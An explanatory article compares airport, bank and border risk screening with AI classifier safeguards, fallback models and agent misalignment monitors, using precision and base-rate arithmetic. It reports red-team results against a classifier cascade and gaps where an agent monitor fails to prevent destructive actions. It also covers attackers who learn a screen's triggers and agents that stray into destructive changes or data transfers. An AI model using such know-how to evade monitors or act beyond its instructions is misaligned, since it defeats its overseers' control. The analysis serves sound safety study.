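# What risk-based screening in fraud and border control teaches AI safeguards that act on flagged requests

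## What do risk-based screening and triggered AI safeguards have in common?

Risk-based screening is a way to police more people or transactions than anyone could examine closely. An automated system cheaply scores every case, and only those that score above a threshold get a closer check. Airports, customs services, banks, card companies and benefit agencies all work this way. The alternative is to check everyone equally, which is affordable only if the checks are light.

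Companies that run large AI models do much the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, let most requests through and intervene in a few. A triggered safeguard is an AI protection that acts only after a request, an answer or an account is flagged. The flag usually comes from a safety classifier, an automated system that reads requests or answers and estimates whether they fall in a forbidden or restricted category.

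The steps come in the same order almost everywhere. Software scores each case as it arrives and flags any whose score passes a threshold the operator chose beforehand. Banks call this flag an alert. The flagged case then gets a secondary check, which is a closer examination or some restriction, before a person or an automated system decides what happens to it. Sometimes the person affected can appeal.

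### One case through each system

When a passenger books a flight within the United States, the airline sends the passenger's full name, date of birth and sex to the Transportation Security Administration before departure, under a prescreening programme called Secure Flight. The agency compares these with government watchlists, applies some further rules, and tells the airline to print the boarding pass, print it with a mark for extra screening, or not print it. Passengers with the mark are called selectees. At the checkpoint, officers pat them down, search their bags by hand and swab for traces of explosives, and let them board if the search finds nothing. Someone who repeatedly runs into trouble can file an inquiry with the Department of Homeland Security and receive a redress number to quote in later bookings. The "score" here is hardly a number, since a name either matches a list closely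 enough or it doesn't, though an older American system, CAPPS, did rate passengers on details of their bookings.

Banks screen transfers more slowly. Suppose an account that normally receives one salary a month takes in six payments from strangers and sends nearly all the money abroad the same afternoon. The bank's monitoring software compares the day's transactions with a set of rules and the customer's own history, and this pattern raises an alert. By then the money has often gone. An analyst reviews what the bank knows about the customer and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. If the bank suspects a crime, American law requires it to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, normally within 30 days, and forbids it to tell the customer. The customer therefore has no ordinary way to appeal.

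When a shopper pays by card, a fraud model takes a fraction of a second to score the payment on its amount, merchant, place and device, and on the card's recent history. If the score is above a threshold, the bank declines the payment or sends the cardholder a message asking whether the purchase is genuine. A cardholder who confirms it can usually try again. Benefit agencies use the same kind of model, but the process is much slower. Software compares a new claim with past claims that proved fraudulent, and if it flags the claim, a caseworker asks for documents while the payment is on hold. The claimant can normally ask for a reconsideration and then go to a tribunal.

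In the AI case, a doctoral student gives Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released to the general public in June 2026, a folder of papers and asks it to put the references into one style. One paper is about toxins. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check every request and everything the model reads: files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services. A page in the folder can therefore raise a flag even though the student typed nothing about toxins. When that happens, the system re-runs the request on Claude Opus 5 instead of letting Fable answer. Opus is less capable, but it can surely still format the references. A notice tells the student about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the student picks Fable again.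 The paper is still in the conversation at that point, so it may raise the same flag.

Nobody at Anthropic looked at anything in that story. The student can edit the message and retry, or send feedback.

### What can follow an AI flag

Refusal is the oldest response. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a separate classifier can also block a request from outside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both as layers of one defence, backed by further offline detection. Only the classifier's refusal closely follows the screening sequence, because a model that declines in its own answer produces no separate score.

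Software developers see that kind of refusal most clearly because they use the model through an API, which lets one program call another. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, or other general harms. A refusal can also arrive partway through an answer, in which case the developer is supposed to discard the partial answer.

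Fallback, the response in the student's case, sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. On Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, the flags cover offensive cybersecurity, a large part of dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons), some specialised engineering for building large AI models, and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). Flagged biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The current version, Fable 5.2, retains strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

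Anthropic has given two reasons for this design. When it launched Fable 5, it argued that an answer from Opus is a far better experience for the user than an outright refusal. The second reason is timing. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic began with a classifier that blocked almost all biology so that everyone else could use the model immediately, instead of waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. Falling back to a weaker model makes such a crude classifier tolerable. The weaker model can't give a would-be weapon maker as much help as Fable could, so the operator doesn't have to decide whether a user is dangerous before letting the conversation continue.

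A user can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or manually sends it to a weaker model. In the API, switching happens only if the developer has enabled it. For about an hour after a conversation switches, the API sends later turns directly to the weaker model. That model runs its own checks, so a request can fail there too. Some flagged requests are blocked outright instead of being sent to a second model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that this happens to attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5.

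For a short time, Fable 5's safeguard also responded to some requests about developing large AI models by limiting the model's effectiveness without notifying users. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced this hidden response with the visible fallback. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the whole category removed.

OpenAI has also used delay. It describes an additional automated check for its GPT-5.6 models that runs while the user waits. The user then sees either the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. The user may retry on a faster, less capable model instead. An account that has recently made many potentially risky requests in biology or cybersecurity may also face the check on every request for a while, whatever the subject.

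With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added a safeguard that monitors the model itself rather than the user. Astra often works as an agent, running commands and moving files for long stretches without supervision. A monitor checks its reasoning and actions for signs that it has strayed from its instructions, which can happen even when the user's request is innocent. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists accessing or transferring sensitive data and making destructive changes as typical cases.

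In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the task may then pause. The user opens the findings, compares them with the agent's assigned task, and can let the work continue if that option is available. The monitor stays on and may pause the task again. In some settings, such as mobile, the chat ends without a detailed explanation.

When a task run through the API is flagged, it stops and the conversation cannot resume. According to OpenAI's technical guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, automatic stopping covers only requests that preserve the conversation's context in certain ways. Some others produce an alert at most, and one older interface is not monitored at all. The guide also explains that the monitor runs alongside the agent without holding each action for approval, so the agent may have deleted the files before the flag appears, and stopping the task does not restore them.

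The last kind of response concerns the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes a process that resembles a bank's investigation. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then review it alongside the surrounding messages and the pattern of behaviour over time, and dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A few cases go on to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban.

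Anthropic likewise issues warnings, bans accounts and puts whole organisations on hold. A banned user can log in to reach an appeal form. Anthropic's warnings to API customers depend on the level of violations across the entire account, which adds a second threshold to the one for each request.

### Four outcomes and three measures

Any screen that flags some cases and not others has four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong. The counts below are invented, and to keep the arithmetic easy, they make harm far more common than it is in most real streams of cases.

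| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Three measures describe the screen:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of harmful cases that the screen flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
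- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the screen flags: 90 / 900 = 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 80 / 170, or about 47%. Studies of police and customs searches call it the hit rate.

People often confuse the last two. A false positive rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of flags are false, because the rate is a share of all harmless cases, not of all flags. In this table, 90 of the 170 flags are false, about 53%. Precision also falls as real threats become rarer, even if sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same.

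Sensitivity is the hardest of the three to measure in practice. An operator who follows up every flag learns something about the top row but has no reason to look at the bottom row, where the 20 missed cases are mixed in with 810 harmless ones. Cardholders report many of the frauds the model missed because the money is theirs, but successful money launderers don't report themselves, and neither do people who get dangerous answers from a chatbot.

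An operator who lowers the threshold catches some of the 20 missed cases but adds to the 90 false alarms. Anthropic describes its own choice as a safety margin, meaning that the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer harmful ones get past. For Fable 5's cybersecurity checks, Anthropic made this margin larger than it had been for earlier models. Improving the score itself can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier, produced new training examples from them and retrained it, aiming to let through more everyday medical questions while still catching the dangerous ones.

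This comparison depends on a shared definition of "harmful", and the systems differ on that more than the table suggests. A bank often counts an alert as productive if it led to a report, even though the bank may never learn whether the customer committed a crime. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, but the biology classifier's scope deliberately includes dual-use research. When a virologist at a vaccine laboratory asks Fable 5 a professional question and gets an answer from Opus 5 instead, the classifier has worked as intended, yet a harmless person has lost access to the better model. That flag is a true positive under Anthropic's definition but a false positive under the definitions above, which count only harmful requests as true positives. Before comparing a published error rate with those of airports or banks, it is therefore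 necessary to check which definition it uses.

### Where the two part ways

Airport prescreening assesses passengers by name and birth date before a scanner checks what they are carrying. AI safeguards mostly start with the content of a request, which works less well for some requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk group includes penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work in this group differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The text of a request may not include this information, so Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the whole group.

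AI companies have begun to score people too, which blurs the contrast. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as an ability trained into Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tighter limits on several subjects for users the company knows or predicts to be under 18. Anthropic is building "account trust signals" into the safeguards on Opus 5, and vetted organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

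Retrying is also much easier with an AI model. A selectee must buy another ticket to find out whether a different booking would have passed. A user of Fable can reword the message and resend it within seconds, and Anthropic's help page recommends editing the message before retrying. However, Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Under OpenAI's account-level checks, further risky requests can prolong the period of extra checking.

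An officer is the first to review a flag at the airport, and an analyst is the first at a bank, but a flagged AI request usually goes to another automated system. Anthropic has described a cascade in which a first screen that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The company likens this to escalating a case "to a manager". The user never learns that the first screen flagged a request unless the classifier flags it too. Human reviewers mostly examine accounts rather than individual requests. A paused Astra task is an exception, since the user who ordered the work reviews it. The closest parallel is a card company's message to a customer, since both checks ask the customer whether they wanted something that was done in their name.

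Finally, a false flag from an AI safeguard can do very little harm. The student with the bibliography got a slightly weaker model for a task that hardly needed a strong one, whereas a wrongly flagged traveller may miss a flight and a benefit claimant may wait weeks for rent money. False flags do more harm to a biologist whose daily work falls inside the restricted area, or to a company whose agent stops halfway through a long job, leaving someone to work out what it had already changed.

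## How often is a flag wrong when real threats are rare?

In the previous section's invented table, one case in ten was harmful. Real screens mostly look for something much rarer, which lowers precision, and a short formula gives the size of the drop.

Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, and suppose N cases arrive. Of these, bN are harmful, and the screen flags sbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and the screen wrongly flags f(1 − b)N. When the correct flags are divided by all the flags, N cancels out, which leaves:

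precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

With the table's values (b = 10%, s = 80%, f = 10%) this gives 47%, as before.

Now suppose harm is much rarer. An AI company handles 10 million requests, and 10 of them come from people trying to build a weapon. Its classifier flags 99% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. On average, it catches 9.9 of the 10 harmful requests and also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 9.9 / 5,009.9, or roughly 0.2%, which means about one flag in 500 is correct.

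This classifier is very good by most standards. Someone who sends it 20 harmless requests a day will get a false flag about once every 100 days, and a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by s / f, which is nearly 2,000. But those odds start at one in a million, so even after a flag they are only about two in a thousand.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change the precision, since only a tenth of a case is left to catch. Precision depends mainly on the false positive rate, which would have to fall to about one in a million, 500 times lower than it is now, for half the flags to be right.

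The same classifier's flags are wrong less often when more of the requests are harmful. Every row below assumes 10 million requests, s = 99% and f = 0.05%.

| Base rate | Harmful requests | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 99 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 5,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 4,995 | 66% |

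Psychologists use the term "base-rate fallacy" for judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while ignoring how rare the event is. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a network producing a million log records a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector caught all of those and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a detector far more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

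An AI company can't look up its row in the table because it doesn't know how many of its users mean harm. Banks and border police don't know their base rates either, but they count how many of their flags human reviewers confirm, which gives a direct estimate of precision. The meaning of that estimate depends on what the reviewers count as a correct flag.

### Bank alerts

*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) drew on industry surveys and 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, police and other specialists. Banks use two measures. The first is the share of alerts that investigators judge neither unusual nor suspicious. Banks call this the false positive rate, but its denominator is alerts, so it is not the f in the formula above. The second is the conversion rate, the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report.

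Redhead's interviewees most often put the share of false alerts at 80–90% and the share that lead to a report at 2–10%. The two don't add up to 100% because an investigator can also find something odd and refer the customer for a fresh background check without filing a report. Interviewees thought the numbers had stayed much the same for decades. Fewer than one in 20,000 of all the transactions that banks monitor ends in a report.

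Conversion rates vary widely around the averages. An industry survey that Redhead cites found rates of 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. Large and irregular transfers are normal in capital markets, which probably explains part of the gap. A few interviewees reported much higher rates. Two compliance professionals had seen 20–30% from conventional systems, and the head of monitoring at one European institution credited regular retuning for a rate above 30%. These people were describing their own systems, so their figures may be flattering, but the figures still suggest that neglect causes some of the wasted alerts. One software specialist told Redhead of mid-sized firms that had left the factory settings on.

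The main cause of banks' false alarms is probably the difficulty of recognising laundering, not neglect. Money launderers, as one of Redhead's interviewees put it, "don't leave a calling card". Banks therefore search for patterns they believe are laundering, with few confirmed examples to learn from, and each bank sees only the part of a scheme that passes through its own accounts. It can set broad rules that flag a lot of innocent activity, or narrow ones that miss a lot of crime. An AI company is in a similar position, because it seldom finds out why someone asked about a pathogen.

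An estimated 50–60% of alerts raised by bank staff lead to a report, a far higher share than for software alerts. A cashier or account manager has considered an innocent explanation before raising the alert. This higher precision doesn't justify switching off the software and relying on staff, because staff can report only what they happen to notice, and precision doesn't measure how much laundering goes unnoticed.

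The conversion rate is not quite precision either, because a report records only a suspicion. If 5% of alerts lead to reports, the share involving actual crime could be lower, because some reported customers may be innocent, or somewhat higher, because investigators close some alerts on guilty customers.

### Passenger records in Europe

European border screening has better data. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking records for flights into and out of the Union to a national police unit, which usually receives them one or two days before departure. Software compares each record with police databases and with preset criteria, such as a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose. An officer must review every match before anyone acts on it.

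In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) found that the software had matched 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and that the units, after reviewing the matches, had passed on 0.11% of passengers to the police or other authorities. For 2018 the shares were 0.25% and 0.04%. The units therefore passed on about 19% of matches in 2019 and 16% in 2018. The Commission presented the low totals as a sign that the system is well targeted, since it leaves the vast majority of travellers alone. The totals do show that the software flags few people, but an ordinary traveller whom it flags would care more about the share of matches that the units pass on.

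The Court of Justice of the EU considered that other figure in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group. It read the Commission's numbers as showing that at least five in six matches were incorrect in both 2018 and 2019. That is right for 2018, at 84%, but the published percentages for 2019 give about 81%, so "more than four in five" would have been safer. The Court called the number of false positives "fairly substantial" but upheld the automated matching as a suitable tool against terrorism and serious crime, because the matching had already identified some dangerous passengers. It added that the system's suitability depends essentially on the human review working properly.

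The European Commission defines a false positive as a match that further checking doesn't confirm, for instance because the passenger only shares a name with someone on a list. A passenger whom the police are looking for is therefore a true positive, whether or not that person has done anything wrong. Some countries tell their units not to pass on matches for offences that the directive doesn't cover, so a few of the matches that the judges counted as incorrect may have identified the right person, but for such an offence.

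A Bundestag paper reports 441,608 automated database hits in Germany in 2022. Officers confirmed 87,845 of them by hand, about 20%. Border police then met 19,827 of the people concerned on arrival, or 4.5% of the original hits. Even this group was very mixed, because the police alerts covered witnesses, possible victims and people to be checked discreetly as well as suspects.

In 2024 the software produced 207,409 database hits, of which officers confirmed and passed on about 90,000, or 43%, according to the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*. Confirmed hits had barely changed, while raw hits had halved even though airlines were sending more records. Better matching would produce this pattern, but a change in the lists might too. Police arrested 1,525 suspects, according to heise online's *BKA*, named after the federal police office that runs the system.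 Precision in 2024 was therefore 43% if a correct flag means a confirmed match, and below 1% if it means an arrest. Neither is the single correct figure, and an arrest is too strict a test for an alert about a witness.

*Passenger data at German police* (2021) attributes many false hits to similarly spelled names and to booking records that lack a date of birth. The American programme described earlier collects every passenger's date of birth, which should prevent many of these mix-ups.

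Austria had a much worse start. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, cites an official answer covering the first months of operation in 2019, when the Austrian unit received about 7.6 million records. The system produced about 490 hits a day, and officers confirmed 51 matches in total. If the daily rate held throughout, only about one hit in a thousand was confirmed, against roughly one in five across the EU that year. Both rates come from systems with the same legal basis and the same kind of data, so an average across units is a poor guide to how well any one unit's matching performs.

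### Why a cascade helps

The fullest public account of these trade-offs in an AI safeguard is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It describes the cascade mentioned earlier, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

They tested four designs. They started with their own version of an earlier system, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. They then replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in the context of the prompt. This was more robust but needed 50% more computing power. Next, they put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, so that the larger one read only about a tenth of the traffic.

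The final version also dropped the smaller classifier. Its first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the AI model already produces internally as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier evaluates the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

The team tested robustness by paying people to attack each system (red-teaming). The attackers looked for a single method that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

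| System | Computing cost of the safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier design, own version | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The team measured the final system's refusals in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without its verdicts reaching users. It covered requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Of every 100,000 requests, the probe escalated about 5,500 (5.5%) to the second stage, which cleared all but 50 (0.05%). If the probe had refused every request it escalated, about 110 times as many requests would have been refused.

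A harmless request counts as a false positive only if both stages flag it, so the false positive rate in the formula becomes the first stage's rate times the second stage's rate on the requests it receives. Here, that is 5.5% times about 0.9%, or 0.05%. The second stage also has a far easier task than the first, because harmful requests are less rare in the traffic that reaches it. In the illustrative example with 10 harmful requests in 10 million, a first stage that sent 5.5% of the traffic and 99% of the harmful requests to the second stage would raise the base rate from one in a million to about 18 in a million.

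Sensitivities multiply too, which is the drawback of a cascade. Two stages that each catch 99% of the harmful requests they see catch 98% together, and the second stage can't recover a request that the first let through. The operator therefore has to set the first threshold low and accept many false flags there. A bank that did this would give its analysts more alerts than they could review, but in the AI cascade another program reviews the flags without the user noticing.

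A second stage is also more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, but this matters less in a first stage.

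The table shows that the final cascade refused slightly more than the exchange classifier running alone on all traffic (0.050% against 0.038%), but used about 40 times less computing power. That saving is how the cascade helps users, since an operator who can't afford to run an accurate classifier on everything would otherwise have to run a cruder one.

The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. The original system's published refusal rate was 0.38%, and a drop from that to 0.05% is a fall of 87%, the figure Anthropic gives in its summary. The 0.073% in the table comes from Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design, and a drop from that to 0.05% is a fall of only about a third. They set the thresholds for that version and for the exchange classifier in the same way, so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.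 Because a refusal rate partly reflects where the operator sets the threshold, the smaller improvement is the fairer estimate of what the new design contributed.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, while Anthropic's summary describes it as refusals of harmless queries. The two are nearly the same if only one query in a million is harmful. If one query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get weapons help, up to a fifth of the refusals would be correct. The published figures don't include how many refused queries were harmful, so the system's precision is unknown.

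"One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts" is not a miss rate either, because most attempts were steps in a search for a working method, and a single working method could serve many people many times. One vulnerability is also too few to rank the last two designs. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up one or two, so finding one doesn't show that the newer design is better. At the earlier design's rate, they would have turned up three or four, so the newest design is probably an improvement on that one. The red-teaming took about 1,700 hours, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the paid programme had found such a method for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

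### When a mostly wrong flag is worth acting on

The European judgment left open how many false matches would be too many, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. Decision theory has a standard answer, at least in form. Let c be the cost of acting on a harmless case and L the loss from letting a harmful one through. If p is the probability that a case is harmful, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pL. Acting is cheaper whenever pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

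p > c / (c + L)

If a miss is as bad as a false flag, the operator should act only on cases that are more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance of harm is enough. In the illustrative example, about one flag in 500 was right, so acting on the flags does more good than harm on average if a miss is more than about 500 times as bad as a false flag. That condition isn't hard to meet when a miss could contribute to a weapon capable of mass killing and a false flag means a slightly worse answer to a chemistry question.

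This is why precision alone doesn't show whether a screen is any good. It would be worth swabbing 500 passengers to find one bomb, but indefensible to freeze 500 families' rent money to find one false benefit claim. Bank staff have to handle each alert, and one specialist told Redhead that handling usually accounts for over 90% of an alert's cost. Banks can therefore tolerate far fewer false flags than a system whose secondary check is another program.

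Operators can easily misapply the rule by using a screen's precision as p. Precision is an average over all flagged cases, whereas p is the probability that one particular case is harmful. A screen can have respectable precision because a few flags are almost certainly right, even though the cases just above its threshold are hardly ever harmful and not worth flagging. The threshold should be set where the next case is barely worth flagging.

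The other mistake is to count all the harm from a catastrophe in L, which should include only the harm the check would prevent. If a refused user can find the same information in a library or from another company's model, L is small even if the weapon is terrible. If the check stops only half of the people it flags, L halves.

### Fable 5's biology requests

Fable 5 is a good test of the rule because Anthropic deliberately set the threshold for flagging very low at launch in June 2026. Most requests about biology or chemistry went to a weaker model, then Opus 4.8. All the safeguards together, including those for cybersecurity and distillation, switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions.

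That 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from the classifier study, because a session contains many requests and counts as flagged if any one of them is. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell at random, a 5% session rate would mean flags on about 0.26% of requests. This conversion is rough because flags cluster heavily on people who work in the restricted fields. The rates are also hard to compare because the Fable safeguards covered far more subjects.

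Anthropic's reasons for the low threshold closely match the terms of the rule. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By the time of Fable 5, it was no longer sure that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, a model with the same underlying abilities as Fable predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy, but Anthropic noted that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. This risk raises L, as does Anthropic's judgement that Fable could give a malicious user capabilities they "could not find anywhere else".

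Estimating p from the text of a request was also hard. Growing a pathogen is a normal step in making a live vaccine, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know this and present dangerous work as ordinary research, so an innocent-looking question lowers p less than one might hope.

Fallback lowers c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting Opus instead of Fable costs someone with a health question the equivalent of 10 cents, and that a full answer to a would-be weapon maker adds $1 million of expected harm. The threshold is then one in 10 million, and very many biology questions would exceed it. If the only option were an outright refusal that cost the user $1, the threshold would be one in a million. But if the expected harm were $1,000, the threshold with fallback would be one in 10,000,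 and blocking almost all biology would look absurd. The calculation's weak point is that reasonable people could hold either estimate of the expected harm, and the rule makes their disagreement explicit but doesn't resolve it.

The August retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants it to catch, then at most roughly 15 of every 100 fallbacks from the launch version were within the intended scope, and the rest were false flags by the company's own definition. The share from people who meant harm must have been far smaller still, since the intended scope includes legitimate professional research.

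The launch threshold was probably a mistake for the everyday questions taken by themselves. Hardly anyone who asks what a blood test result means is building a weapon, so these flags, just above the threshold, were the least worth acting on. But in June Anthropic did not have a classifier that could reliably separate such questions from dangerous ones, and delaying the launch until it had one would have made every user wait, including the large majority who never ask about biology. The crude block is therefore defensible, provided that it was temporary and that L was large.

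The case for a low threshold is weaker for the requests that still fall back. These include virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A false flag here costs more than 10 cents, and if it delays a medicine, patients lose as well as the researcher. L is also highest in these fields, so a low threshold may still be right, but the argument used for questions about blood tests isn't enough to justify it.

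It is also uncertain how much protection the August revision gave up. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The company describes both a finer distinction between requests and a smaller safety margin. A finer distinction does not add missed cases, but a smaller margin might. Anthropic's announcement gives a figure for the fallbacks that disappeared but not for the harmful requests that may now get through.

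## Can people learn what triggers a flag, and what protection remains if they do?

The calculations so far treated a screen's sensitivity as fixed. That works for a disease, which doesn't change when a laboratory introduces a new test. But smugglers and fraudsters can learn what raises a flag, then change their methods or send someone else. Because of this profile gaming, a screen that would have caught 80% of last year's offenders may catch far fewer of next year's.

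After September 2001, American officials and researchers argued about how much this mattered at airports. Norman Mineta, then the transport secretary, called a strong prescreening system the "foundation" of aviation security, while sceptics thought terrorists could easily learn their way around it. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, built a small model that makes the assumptions of both sides explicit. It rests on four quantities:

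- **C** is the chance that the system flags an attacker. It is the same thing as sensitivity.
- **p1** is the chance that the basic check, which everyone goes through, stops the attack.
- **p2** is the chance that the secondary check stops it. The secondary check includes the basic one, so p2 is never lower than p1.
- **T** is the lowest chance of success at which the attacker still tries.

An attacker faces the secondary check with probability C and only the basic check otherwise, so the chance of stopping an attack is Cp2 + (1 − C)p1. Rearranged, this is:

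chance of stopping the attack = p1 + C(p2 − p1)

In the full model, some unflagged passengers are also sent to the secondary check at random, which changes the result very little if they are few. Under the formula, every attacker faces at least p1, and a flag adds only the difference between the two checks.

Martonosi and Barnett's rough guesses of p1 = 20%, p2 = 50% and C = 50% give a 35% chance of stopping an attack. Raising C by 10 percentage points adds 3 points. Raising p1 by 10 points adds 10 if p2 rises by the same amount, which could well happen because the secondary check includes the basic one. Their example is replacing metal detectors with machines that also detect plastic explosives.

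If the new machine finds only things that a hand search would have found anyway, p2 stays the same. Ten more points on p1 then help only against unflagged attackers and add 10 × (1 − C), or 5 points, which is still more than the 3 points from a better profile. But if C were 60% and p2 were 85%, improving p1 alone would add 4 points and improving C would add 6.5. So "fix the basic check first" is a good rule of thumb, but it can fail when the secondary check is far better than the basic one.

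If p2 equals p1, the second term disappears. The system could then flag every attacker and stop no more of them than if it flagged nobody.

### The flags on September 11

On the morning of September 11, 2001, airlines used CAPPS to choose passengers for extra security measures. Martonosi and Barnett, working from early press accounts, wrote that CAPPS had flagged six of the 19 hijackers. CBS News' *Hijackers Aroused Suspicion* gave the same number and reported that airlines had singled out three more for other reasons, mostly problems with their documents.

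The official inquiry later found that more of the hijackers had been selected. According to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the computer selected eight, and a check-in agent at Dulles airport picked two brothers he found suspicious. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* attribute all ten selections to CAPPS and add that the computer apparently chose one of the hijackers, Mohamed Atta, at random. Excluding Atta and the two brothers, the profile flagged seven of the 19 hijackers, or 37%. Martonosi and Barnett cite an earlier estimate of 90–96% for C, so even informed guesses about this number have varied widely.

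All ten flagged hijackers boarded. Being a selectee affected only a passenger's checked bags, which the airline either scanned for explosives or kept off the plane until the passenger had boarded. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* explains that the Federal Aviation Administration was mainly worried about someone planting a bomb and not boarding. Several of the flagged hijackers had checked no bags, so the flag had no effect on them.

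Airlines had once searched selectees' hand luggage too, but the 9/11 Commission's *Adaptation* reports that they stopped when the system was computerised in 1997, mainly because of concerns about discrimination and queues. A hand search might not have helped, since the rules allowed knives with blades under four inches and screeners who found one usually gave it back. For this plot p2 was almost equal to p1, and all 19 men would have got through even if the profile had flagged every one of them.

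The seven flags are also poor evidence of how well CAPPS would have worked against people trying to avoid it. The plotters had taken surveillance flights inside the United States and watched the security system in operation. Martonosi and Barnett point out that the hijackers knew the extra screening posed no threat to their plan. If it had, they might have tried harder to avoid selection.

### An attacker who tests the system first

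Suppose a lone attacker can take a flight without a weapon, see whether the system flags him, and then decide whether to attack. In Martonosi and Barnett's worked example, p1 is 20%, p2 is 85%, C is 60% and nobody gets a random check. The attacker will not attack if his chance of success is below 25% (T = 0.25).

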